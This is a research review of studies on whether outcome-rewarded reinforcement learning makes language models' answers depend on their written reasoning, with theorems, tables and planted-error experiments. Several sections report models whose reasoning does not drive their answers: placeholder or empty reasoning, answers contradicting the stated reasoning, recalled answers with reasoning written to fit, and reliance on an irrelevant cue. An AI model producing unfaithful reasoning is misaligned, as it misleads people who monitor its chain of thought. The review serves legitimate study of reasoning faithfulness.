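If the model can write out the points, a single layer is enough, because each step only requires finding the link that starts at the current point. Written solutions other than following the chain can also earn the reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that usually steps backwards, occasionally steps forwards, and almost never crosses to the other chain. This model takes many steps but nearly always ends at the right point.

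They then prove which of these solutions training finds. The model starts with a slight preference for stepping forwards over stepping backwards, which stands in for what a real model learns in pretraining, and it has some chance of crossing to the other chain. Suppose a share c of the training puzzles start within a few steps of the end. After a training time of order n²/(cε²) at most, where n is the length of the chain, the model steps forwards with probability at least 1 − ε at every point. This holds for any starting point, including ones further from the end than the model met in training. (The proof also requires a gap in difficulty between the easy puzzles and the rest, but the experiments suggest that this is unnecessary.)

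Training fails without easy puzzles. If every puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's responses stay almost the same as before training for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The reason is that an untrained model soon gets lost. Once it jumps to a distant point, it is equally likely to finish at either end, whatever it did before. Suppose it jumps with probability 20% at each step and otherwise moves forwards. From two steps away, it stays on course 64% of the time and is right by luck in half of the other cases, so its average reward is 0.82. Lowering the chance of a jump to 19% adds about 0.008. From fifty steps away, the average is 0.50001, and the same improvement adds only about 0.000006. Stepping forwards is just as sensible on the long puzzle, but doing it slightly more often barely changes the reward until the model already does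 it reliably.

So the proof shows training strengthening an existing weak dependence on written steps, but it does not show that training can create that dependence.

### The experiments on Qwen and Llama

Ran-Milo and colleagues first checked the result on single-layer transformers without most of the simplifying assumptions. On chains of 12 points, the trained model got 99.3% of the puzzles right and followed the chain directly on 94.2%. When they trained it only on puzzles that started at most four steps from the end, it solved every test puzzle by following the chain, including puzzles that started up to eleven steps from the end.

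They then trained two ordinary language models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a similar but less artificial task. Each problem is a shuffled list of equations with 15 variables, all equal to 0 or 1. Most of the variables depend on one or two others, and the model has to find the value of one of them. The difficulty is the length of the longest series of dependencies leading to that variable. The models trained with GRPO for 800 steps, with a reward for the correct final answer in the required format and no instructions on how to reason. The table gives their accuracy on the hardest problems, at level 15:

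| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Levels up to 15, mixed | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels up to 10, mixed | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The answer is always 0 or 1, so the models in the first row were practically guessing. More training would probably not have helped, because their accuracy had levelled off. The models in the last row did far better, although they had never trained on problems as hard as those in the test.

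Mixed training also gives the model more variety, so the researchers compared two sets with three levels each. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15, so variety alone was not enough. Training only on very simple problems also failed to carry over to the hardest ones.

In one of Qwen's correct solutions, the model calculates the other 14 variables one at a time, starting from the single value given. To see how common such methods were, the researchers used a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain, and used GPT-5.1 to classify 100 correct solutions. It classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating forwards. This is good evidence about what the model writes, but weaker evidence that its answer depends on what it writes.

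### How far the proof reaches

The theorem about training covers a one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified form of the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Only one of the transformer's two weight matrices changes during training, and each update follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples. The experiments suggest that the main result holds without most of these restrictions, which matter less than the choice of task.

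Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem about training compares two written solutions to a puzzle, the direct walk along the chain and the wandering one. It shows that training favors the direct walk even though the reward does not distinguish between them. The theorem does not cover whether a model uses its written text or ignores it, because the puzzle they chose requires written steps.

It is also unclear which real tasks require written reasoning. The level-15 problems contain at most 14 consecutive dependencies, and a theorem about arbitrarily long chains does not show that a model with dozens of layers needs to write these out. The results of training only on level 15 are more relevant. A model that could easily learn to solve the problems in one pass should have done so and earned the reward, but both models stayed near chance. Models of this size therefore probably had no easy way to learn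 to solve the problems without written steps.

### Dependence before and after training

Some of the clearest results in favour of this view come from Fu and colleagues, who measured dependence directly by running their random-reasoning test at several points during GRPO training on mathematics problems. They express the fall in accuracy as a share of the largest fall possible, so 100% means that the model lost all of its accuracy. In training that started from the base model Qwen2.5-3B, this share rose from 5% to 98% on addition within 600 steps and was still 98% after 2,000. It rose from 48% to 80% on multiplication and from 79% to 88% on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

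The results were different when training started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model:

| Task | Before GRPO | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% | 93.8% |
| Multiplication | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| MATH500 | 90.2% | 72.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9% | 39.2% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1% | 46.0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Average | 61.2% | 58.7% |

The average fell slightly, and only addition showed a clear rise. Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RLVR improved the model's causal structure, because the number of tasks with what they consider the ideal structure rose from one to four. A task counts as ideal if changing the reasoning has a significant effect on the answer and adding a misleading remark to the question does not. The reasoning already had a significant effect on the answer in all six tasks before training, so the number rose because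 misleading remarks had less effect afterwards. This made the answers more robust, but they did not on average depend more on the reasoning.

The instruction-tuned model was already at 69% on addition before any of this training, compared with 5% for the base model. So some of the base model's rise may come from learning to write out its work and then answer from it, which other kinds of training can also teach.

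### Three checkpoints of Olmo on addition

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The models added numbers with two, four or six digits, so every intermediate result, including the carries, was known in advance.

In one experiment, each checkpoint was given reasoning written by each of the others before producing its final answer, much as Li and colleagues transplant reasoning between image-scoring models. Reasoning from the RLVR checkpoint led to higher accuracy than reasoning from the other two, whichever checkpoint received it. Given the same reasoning, all three checkpoints did about equally well. RLVR had made the reasoning more useful, but there was no sign that it had changed how the model used written reasoning.

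Results on a separate set of 100 problems with two or four digits also show this. The SFT checkpoint was right 89% of the time when given its own reasoning and 96% when given the RLVR checkpoint's. The RLVR checkpoint was right 91% of the time when given the SFT checkpoint's reasoning and 95% when given its own. Much of the difference probably comes from the RLVR checkpoint's reasoning being correct more often, since its solutions had ended in the right answer on 97 problems and the SFT checkpoint's on 90.

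Without written reasoning, the two checkpoints scored 99% and 98%, so they could solve almost all of these sums directly. On ten problems that both checkpoints got right this way, the SFT checkpoint's written reasoning led to a wrong answer. Given that reasoning, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the RLVR checkpoint gave it on seven. An answer can therefore depend on reasoning that the model did not need. Ten problems are too few to show that RLVR weakened this tendency, but the results don't support the view that RLVR strengthened it.

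Dalton also measured how much individual statements matter. The method stops later tokens from drawing on one statement and records how far the model's predicted probabilities shift, in nats. Statements that applied a carry had more influence in the RLVR checkpoint than in the SFT checkpoint, whereas restatements of the problem and formatting had little influence in any of them. This looks like the effect that the view predicts, except that most of the change had already happened before RLVR. The table gives the average shifts for statements of all kinds, together with accuracy:

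| Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the next statement | 0.751 | 1.315 | 1.424 |
| Shift in the answer, for statements in the last fifth of the reasoning | 0.286 | 0.470 | 0.489 |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 84.1% | 80.8% | 93.1% |

About 84% of the rise in the first row, and about 90% in the second, occurred during the DPO stage, which does not directly reward correct answers. The DPO checkpoint was nearly as sensitive to its reasoning as the RLVR checkpoint, but reasoning did not make it more accurate. RLVR is therefore not the obvious cause of the rise. The stages also used different training data, so the DPO method itself may not be the cause either.

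A second test weakens the contrast with SFT, because both checkpoints relied heavily on the carries when they had to keep writing. They continued from reasoning that the RLVR checkpoint had begun, while Dalton blocked access to the statement that produced a carry and the one that used it. This lowered the RLVR checkpoint's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair of statements lowered it to 78.6%. The SFT checkpoint's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1% with the carry statements blocked and to 89.3% with a random pair blocked.

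The accuracy figures should also be read with some caution. Reasoning raised the RLVR checkpoint's accuracy by 6.2 points and the SFT checkpoint's by 5.0, but only the first gain is statistically significant. On the 290 problems that both checkpoints completed with and without reasoning, the gains were 6.2 points for RLVR and 2.4 for SFT, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.255). This comparison also leaves out responses that never finished, which were common for the RLVR checkpoint. That checkpoint completed only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems both with and without reasoning, so the comparison most often omits the hardest sums, where written reasoning should matter most.

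### What the view predicts

The argument from necessity applies only to tasks that a model can't solve without written reasoning. It predicts that outcome-based training will make answers on those tasks depend more on the reasoning. Olmo can do tasks like two-digit addition without written reasoning, so finding no increase there would not count against the argument.

To test the prediction, researchers can measure how well a model does each task without written reasoning by training a second copy to answer immediately. If that copy stays near chance while the copy that reasons improves, the reasoning copy's answers should rely more on its written reasoning after training than before. This increase should also be larger for longer versions of the same kind of problem, such as equations with more dependencies.

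Some results fit this view. Yu and colleagues find that CIR and SR rise reliably only on tasks where training raises accuracy by more than 50 points, and a model that improves that much probably could not answer well without written reasoning before training. The drop in dependence on reasoning that Fu and colleagues find in their instruction-tuned model on MATH500 is harder to explain, because a model with 3 billion parameters should need to write out its work on many competition problems.

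Whether a task has a direct path can also change during training. A model that at first needs to write out every carry may later learn to add the same numbers in a single pass. After that, using what it writes no longer increases its reward.

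## The view that outcome rewards leave the reasoning optional

A model that can answer correctly straight from the question earns the full reward regardless of the reasoning it writes first. In that case, outcome-based training does nothing to keep the answer dependent on the written reasoning, and dependence can fall while accuracy rises. The main evidence for this view comes from Yu and colleagues' puzzles and from several studies of models that answer questions about images.

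### When using the text pays

Suppose a model follows its written reasoning with probability w and otherwise answers directly from the question. The reasoning leads to the right answer with probability r, and the direct path does so with probability d. The average reward is then

J = w · r + (1 − w) · d

A small increase in w changes J by r − d times that increase. If r = 0.8 and d = 0.3, following the text more often raises the reward, which is the situation in the argument from necessity. If r and d are both 0.8, w does not affect the reward and can drift up or down. If r = 0.8 and d = 0.9, training lowers w, so the model becomes more accurate while its answers depend less on its written reasoning.

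Training also changes r and d. A model might begin with r at 0.6 and d at 0.3, so w rises. If training then raises r to 0.9 and d to 0.95, w starts to fall. Dependence can therefore rise and then fall within a single run, and a measurement taken only at the end would not show this. The values also differ between questions, so a model could learn to rely on its text for long multiplications and ignore it for short ones.

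*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a reason to expect cases where d is higher than r. If a model starts out confident and then makes a mistake in its working, it may do better by returning to its first answer than by following the mistake to its conclusion. This is an argument about which strategy would work better, and there is little evidence for it in reasoning-trained models. The researchers tested only one such model. They had some success in reading the final answer from its internal activity, but little success in changing the answer by altering that activity.

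Some models start out more accurate when they answer directly than when they reason first. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on seven sets of questions about where things are in a picture. It got 64.2% right when it answered immediately and 59.7% when prompted to reason first.

### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues (ICML 2026) took their problems from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and mark. They chose 40 tasks, including word sorting, matrix rotation, small sudokus and simple integration, and avoided those that the model already solved nearly always or never. For each task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight responses per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. With 128 examples per batch, training lasted about 156 batches,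 a short run compared with the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

They measured CIR and SR. CIR is near zero when cutting the reasoning short barely changes the answer's probability. SR is low when a second model needs the question as well as the reasoning to reach the same answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1.

CIR did not fall on 21 tasks, and SR did not fall on 23. These figures are good evidence that RLVR does not reliably make answers depend more on the written reasoning, but they do not show that RLVR usually reduces that dependence.

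The model's CIR and SR on each task before training partly predicted their values afterwards, with rank correlations across tasks of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) If the reward put strong pressure on the reasoning, in either direction, it should have erased more of the initial differences between tasks. But the correlation for CIR is only moderate, so many tasks changed rank.

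Some of the reasoning became almost empty. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells, the trained Qwen model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle and find the right numbers. Llama-3.2-3B, which Yu and colleagues trained on the same tasks, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. But on linear equations, the trained Qwen model wrote out each step. To solve 91a + 101 = 2103, it subtracted 101, divided 2002 by 91 and got 22. Yu and colleagues also tried DrGRPO, a variant of the training algorithm GRPO, on five tasks and got very similar reasoning, so GRPO itself probably did not cause the empty text.

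A CIR near zero can mean that the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason, as Yu and colleagues interpret it, or that the model stayed unsure throughout. The second case can easily happen when the answer is a whole matrix, because doubt about several of its tokens gives the complete answer a low probability even after the reasoning. If the reasoning raises that probability from 2% to 10%, the answer becomes five times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.015. One would also need the final probabilities to tell an early decision from lasting uncertainty.

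### A copy trained to answer immediately

The best evidence that the low scores reflect a direct path from question to answer comes from a second round of training. Yu and colleagues trained new copies of the model with the same settings, but instructed them to answer immediately, with no reasoning.

On tasks where the reasoning copy ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, it was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the copy that answered immediately, so the model could learn those tasks just as well without writing any reasoning. On tasks where either score ended higher, the reasoning copy was 18 points more accurate.

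This comparison comes close to testing the argument from necessity, and the 18-point gap is what that argument predicts, because tasks with high CIR tend to be ones where written reasoning helps. But Yu and colleagues sorted the tasks by their final CIR, and a task with a high final CIR may have had a high CIR from the start. The comparison therefore does not show that training made answers depend more on the written reasoning in tasks that needed it.

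The gap on the other tasks may be small because both copies learned the task directly, or because neither learned it well. On eight tasks with scores near zero, accuracy levelled off at about 30% with plain RLVR, but reached 50% to 63% when the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions. So at least some of these tasks had a better written method that outcome-based training did not find. In the formula, r was low at the start because the model wrote poor solutions, so the reward did little to push the model towards using them.

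Similar comparisons on other tasks have had mixed results. *Stop Thinking, Start Looking* (2026) trained models to answer questions about documents such as scanned pages. The version without reasoning was more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of document, and the version with reasoning wrote less and less as training went on. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used questions about what the characters in a story believe. Training without reasoning helped there too, but less than training with it. The reward covered only the answer and its format in these comparisons, so the results probably differ because of how much of each task a model can do in one step.

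### Does dependence rise when accuracy rises a lot?

If CIR and SR rise reliably only where accuracy improves by more than 50 points, as Yu and colleagues conclude, tasks with bigger gains in accuracy should also tend to have bigger gains in both scores. The table gives the rank correlations between these gains for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model | Accuracy gain and CIR gain | Accuracy gain and SR gain |
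|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.59 (p = 0.0003) | 0.45 (p = 0.01) |
| 3B | 0.17 (p = 0.31) | 0.57 (p = 0.0001) |
| 7B | 0.22 (p = 0.26) | 0.17 (p = 0.39) |

The claim rests on the 3B model, where the pattern holds for SR but is weak for CIR. There could still be a threshold despite the weak correlation if only a few tasks lay above it. Yu and colleagues report that SR fell on 63% of the tasks with gains below 50 points, which fits 17 declines among 27 tasks and would leave 13 of the 40 tasks above the threshold. If CIR had risen on all 13 and had otherwise been unrelated to accuracy, the correlation should have been about 0.46. With 40 tasks, a true correlation of 0.46 could just about produce the observed 0.17 by chance. So the claim is reasonable for SR, but their data give it little support for CIR, the score that measures dependence.

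Results from the other models are inconclusive. The 1.5B model ended with low scores on most tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B did on many. On the 7B model, SR generally rose, but CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks. Larger models may therefore learn to write reasoning that is easier to check without depending on it any more than before.

Even the same task can go either way. Advanced geometry is one of the tasks on which both scores rose for the 3B model. But Yu and colleagues also describe a run on it in which both scores fell, and the reasoning shrank from an explanation of how a triangle's altitudes meet to an instruction to use the formula. (They attribute this run to the 3B model as well, which contradicts their main results, so it probably belongs to one of the others.)

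Their result on harder mathematics gives the opposing view more support. On the most difficult competition problems in the MATH dataset, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Both scores rose clearly with a 45-point gain in accuracy, so 50 points of accuracy is not a sharp boundary. Competition problems are also more like the tasks developers use to train reasoning models than matrix puzzles are.

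An example that Yu and colleagues print from this run shows that a higher score does not guarantee correct reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. Before training, the model described the two boundaries and stopped. After training, it wrote a long derivation, wrongly identified the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A reader who checked the reasoning could find this mistake, but the response earns the full reward because the reward depends only on the final answer.

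### Reasoning that helps another model more than its author

Li and colleagues distinguished reasoning that is useful from reasoning that is needed by giving text from one model to another. Their models write a short assessment of a photograph and then rate its quality. A score-trained model earns a reward if its rating is close enough to the average rating from human viewers. A rank-trained model earns a reward for putting pairs of images in the same order as the viewers did.

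In the swap test, the model sees one image but gets the reasoning it wrote about a different, randomly chosen image. The table shows the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings of the image it actually sees. The images come from KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted pictures, and the trained models learned from other images in the same set. "Base" means Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but not this reinforcement learning.

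| Model | Own reasoning | Another image's reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 0.601 | 0.053 | −0.548 |
| Score-trained 7B | 0.893 | 0.809 | −0.084 |
| Rank-trained 7B | 0.931 | 0.920 | −0.011 |
| Base 32B | 0.576 | −0.038 | −0.614 |
| Score-trained 32B | 0.819 | 0.393 | −0.426 |

The base 7B model almost completely ignored the picture when given the wrong text. Its ratings then matched the human ratings of the other image (0.598) about as well as they had matched those of the right image before the swap. After training, the 7B models mostly rated the picture they were given. The same pattern held on KonIQ-10k, a set of ordinary photographs, where the loss from the swap shrank from 0.683 for the base 7B model to 0.039 and 0.004 for the models trained on that set.

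The 32B model still lost about half of its correlation. Li and colleagues trained only one model of this size, so the difference between 7B and 32B could be specific to that run.

Two further measurements suggest that the trained models still used the text. After a swap, the score-trained 32B model's ratings correlated 0.667 with the quality of the other image, compared with 0.584 for the base 32B model. Ratings moved toward the other image's quality for 85% of images with the score-trained 7B model, compared with 71% with the base 7B model. The trained 7B model thus responded to its text more consistently than the base model did, but the response was small compared with the effect of the picture.

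The base model also probably never needed its reasoning. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, the base 7B model's correlation rose by 0.050, and when they shuffled its words, it rose by 0.019. So this model could already rate images without reasoning, but it followed wrong text when given some. Dependence in the sense of this debate did fall, since changing the text changed the answer less. But the main change was that the 7B models became less likely to follow their text over the picture, which is an improvement for rating photographs.

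Li and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that the other had written about the same image. The base 7B model's correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876 when it used the score-trained 7B model's reasoning. The score-trained model's correlation fell only from 0.893 to 0.879 when it used the base model's reasoning. Training had made the reasoning far more useful to the base model, but the score-trained model did almost as well with worse reasoning.

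If training makes a model better at noticing blur, it can improve both the model's written description of the blur and the rating it gives without writing a description first. The base model notices less, so it gains a lot from reading the trained model's description. The trained model already has the same information from the image, so it gains little. Someone who judged the reasoning only by how much it helped another model would wrongly conclude that the trained model's answers had come to depend on it.

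At 32B, the reasoning was useful to both models. The base model's score rose from 0.576 to 0.792 when it was given the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model's score fell from 0.819 to 0.659 when it was given the base model's. Reasoning can therefore be both useful and needed, but neither implies the other.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the reward would strengthen a model's reliance on a cue unrelated to picture quality. They added a neutral sentence to each prompt, either once or eight times, and for about 90% of the training images the number of repetitions matched whether people had rated the image low or high. When the test images followed the same pattern, the model scored 0.891, against 0.822 for a control model trained with the sentences added at random. When the pattern was reversed, it scored 0.594 and the control scored 0.825. The experiment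 shows that outcome-based training will strengthen reliance on an irrelevant cue if the cue predicts the right answer, but not whether the sentence affected the rating directly or through the reasoning.

### Correct answers that contradict the reasoning

Swapping text between models takes a lot of work, and most studies of image questions use a simpler check, in which a judge model reads the reasoning and decides whether its conclusion matches the final answer. In one of Kancheti and colleagues' examples, the reasoning concludes that the object is a lamp but the model answers "box", so the answer did not come from that conclusion. When the two match, the model may still have chosen the answer before writing the reasoning, so a match doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

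Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on spatial and counting questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. Accuracy rose during training, while the share of responses with consistent reasoning generally declined. Adding 2,100 geometry problems, where explicit working ought to matter more, did not stop the decline. The researchers note that they measured consistency, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. They also warn that results varied strikingly between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes by more than the choice of training data did, so the general direction is better established than the size of the effect in any one run.

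The same team tested five released models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from this Qwen model. They filled the reasoning section with a stock phrase, so that the models had to answer without reasoning. Across five sets of questions, accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 points, and it rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons. These models can plainly get from question to answer without written reasoning. But removing the reasoning also made their answers less certain, so the text had been affecting the probabilities even where it made little difference to accuracy.

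Kancheti and colleagues measured the drift in a 7B model that they fine-tuned on about 45,000 examples of reasoning and then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses in which the reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. On MindCube, one of the hardest sets, that share reached 57.1%. The original model had scored 64.2% by answering immediately, only about one point below the trained model. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model going back to answering directly, as it could before training.

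In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) counted how many correct answers were consistent with the reasoning, using mathematical and general questions with images. RLVR raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the net gain was in correct answers that the reasoning did not support.

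That comparison leaves out an earlier improvement. The share of correct and consistent answers rose to about 51% in the first 20 to 30 steps, then fell back by step 140. This would be expected if the model first learned to reason better and then came to rely more on the direct path than the written one, but it does not prove that this happened. Contradictions became more common in both the 7B model and a 3B model, which started with more of them.

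Written reasoning may still affect a model's answer when the two contradict each other. *GRPO-CARE* (2025), which reported the same mismatch a year earlier, found that the trained models looked at the image more thoroughly while they wrote, including at objects that the text never mentioned. Writing could therefore help a model find the right part of the image even if its stated conclusion is wrong. Testing this would require replacing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, which the consistency check does not do.

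### Small models and easy tasks

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, often on tasks that they can do without written reasoning. Dependence should not increase in those cases even if the opposing view is right. Many questions about images can be answered from the picture alone, and Yu and colleagues' control shows that many of their puzzles can also be solved without written reasoning. Dependence rose on tasks where written reasoning was harder to do without, such as competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues' runs were also short, and a limit of 1,024 tokens leaves little room for the long reasoning that made DeepSeek-R1-Zero successful.

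This reply is right about what the studies can show. They refute the idea that rewarding correct answers is enough to make a model use its reasoning, but they do not show that the model depends less on its reasoning for problems it cannot solve any other way.

Zhao and colleagues add some support from larger systems. They ran their consistency check on o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the reasoning and the answer agreed much more often than in the open models. They take this as a sign that the problem comes from how open models are currently trained. Which difference matters is unclear, because the companies do not publish their full training methods, and some may reward more than the answer.

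Size alone does not make the reasoning necessary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity as it writes. On easy questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probe could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models' internal answers developed much more during the reasoning. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

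Very large models also write reasoning that they do not need, and the amount depends on the question. Boppana and colleagues did not compare the models with versions from before reinforcement learning, so their results do not show that the reward caused this. Scale may even weaken the necessity argument, because a much larger model may not need written reasoning for a problem that a 3B model has to write out.

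Difficulty is not a complete safeguard either, since a model may remember the answer to a hard problem. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) looked for this in mathematics by comparing two ways of describing a response with reasoning c and answer s:

Δ = [K(s) + K(c | s)] − [K(c) + K(s | c)]

K stands for the length of the shortest description. If the answer follows from the reasoning, it should be shorter to describe the reasoning first and then the answer, which makes Δ positive. On MATH-500, which did not overlap with the training data, Δ stayed large and positive before and after reinforcement learning. On DeepScaleR problems that did overlap, it fell almost to zero after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that on about half of these problems the model recalled the answer and then wrote reasoning to fit. They inferred this from the statistics of the responses without altering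 any reasoning, so it is weaker evidence than a swap or truncation test. But it means that a change in how much answers depend on the reasoning in hard problems is difficult to interpret unless researchers know whether the model had seen the answers.

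## Whether resisting a planted error shows that the reasoning is unused

When researchers plant an error in the written reasoning, models that reason at length tend to follow the error less often than ordinary instruction-tuned models do. This could mean that their answers depend little on the written reasoning, as one would expect if rewarding only final answers leaves the reasoning optional. Or the models may process the text closely enough to detect the error, which would mean they use their reasoning more than a model that carries the error through to its answer.

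Suppose a planted error changes "340 + 68" to "340 + 58" in a model's working for 17 × 24. The model might still answer 408 because it computed the product without using the working, or because it writes "wait, 17 × 4 is 68" and redoes the addition. The test result is the same in both cases, although the answer depends on the written reasoning only in the second.

### Errors propagate more on harder questions

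Jia and Mu worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They took 7,691 of its correct solutions, planted one error at a time and had the model continue, which gave 21,238 continuations. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic, language and arithmetic tasks that are difficult for language models.

In one of their examples, a solution reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." They change it so that she buys 7 and the total is 12. If the model continues with 12 apples, the error has propagated. If it continues with 8 without mentioning the error, that is silent bypass. If it points out that the problem says 3, that is self-correction.

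They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions:

| Model | Question set | Accuracy before the error | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
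| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama both followed more errors on the sets where they were less accurate. Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors on every set. Jia and Mu conclude that answers depend more on the written reasoning as a task gets harder for the model doing it. This fits the argument from necessity, since a model can recover from a broken step only if it has another way to reach the answer.

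The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked 35 of the BIG-Bench Hard cases that the software had counted as propagated errors and found that the model had given the right answer in 14. In a random sample of 25 cases, they counted 6 propagated errors, while the software counted 11. The order of the three question sets stayed the same.

### Separating difficulty from the kind of error

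The comparison between question sets has a flaw, because Jia and Mu at first planted numerical errors only in GSM8K and verbal errors only in the other two sets. Gemma might have resisted the errors in GSM8K because numerical errors are easy to resist. They therefore planted verbal errors in GSM8K, such as a confident claim that the answer is some wrong number, and numerical errors in the hardest arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often each kind propagated:

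| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error propagated more on the harder task. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much damage on either task as more than doubling it.

In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation in whether an error propagates, and the kind of error accounts for only 0.8%. This overstates the contrast. On multistep arithmetic, numerical errors propagated more than three times as often as verbal ones. The hardest category in the model contains only numerical errors, so that whole increase is counted as an effect of difficulty. Going by the counts they report, the model also explains only about 11% of the total variation.

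Better evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same five kinds of verbal error in every subject. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it had answered 93% of the questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it had answered 36% correctly.

This makes difficulty a serious confounder when comparing error propagation before and after training. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more accurate, so the same questions become easier for it. If training raised a model's accuracy from 58% to 87%, Gemma's results suggest that far fewer errors would propagate even if the model used its reasoning exactly as before. Training also changes which questions are tested, because researchers plant errors only in solutions that were originally correct. A fair comparison would use questions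 on which the model's accuracy without reasoning is the same before and after training. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by accuracy with reasoning, which only roughly indicates accuracy without it.

Even on easy questions, resisting a planted error does not show that a model ignores its reasoning in ordinary use. A cashier who reads prices off a screen will still charge the usual amount for milk when the screen shows two hundred pounds, because the cashier also knows the usual price. Similarly, a model may take 68 from its text when the text is right and recalculate it when the text is wrong. Planting an error shows whether the model has another way to get the answer, but not how often it uses that way when the text is right.

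### Why bypass and self-correction are hard to tell apart

If R1-Distill noticed the errors and corrected them in writing, its low rate of error propagation would suggest that it was using its written reasoning. The table seems to support this, since R1-Distill corrected itself more often than Gemma and Llama did on every question set. But the split between bypass and self-correction changes with the wording of the judge model's instructions.

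One example shows why. They planted the claim "not(True) evaluates to True" in a logic problem. Gemma then correctly worked out "not(True) and False" as "False and False", without commenting on the planted claim. It may have rejected the claim, or it may never have taken it into account. The judge's main instructions were to count such cases as self-correction, because the model had used the right value. A stricter version counted them as bypass unless the model showed that it had noticed the error.

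The stricter instructions agreed with the human labels 84% of the time, and the main instructions 63%. Of 119 continuations that Jia and Mu originally classed as self-correction, human labellers classed 86 as bypass. The self-correction rates in the table are therefore too high for Gemma, and probably for the other two models, whose continuations nobody labelled by hand.

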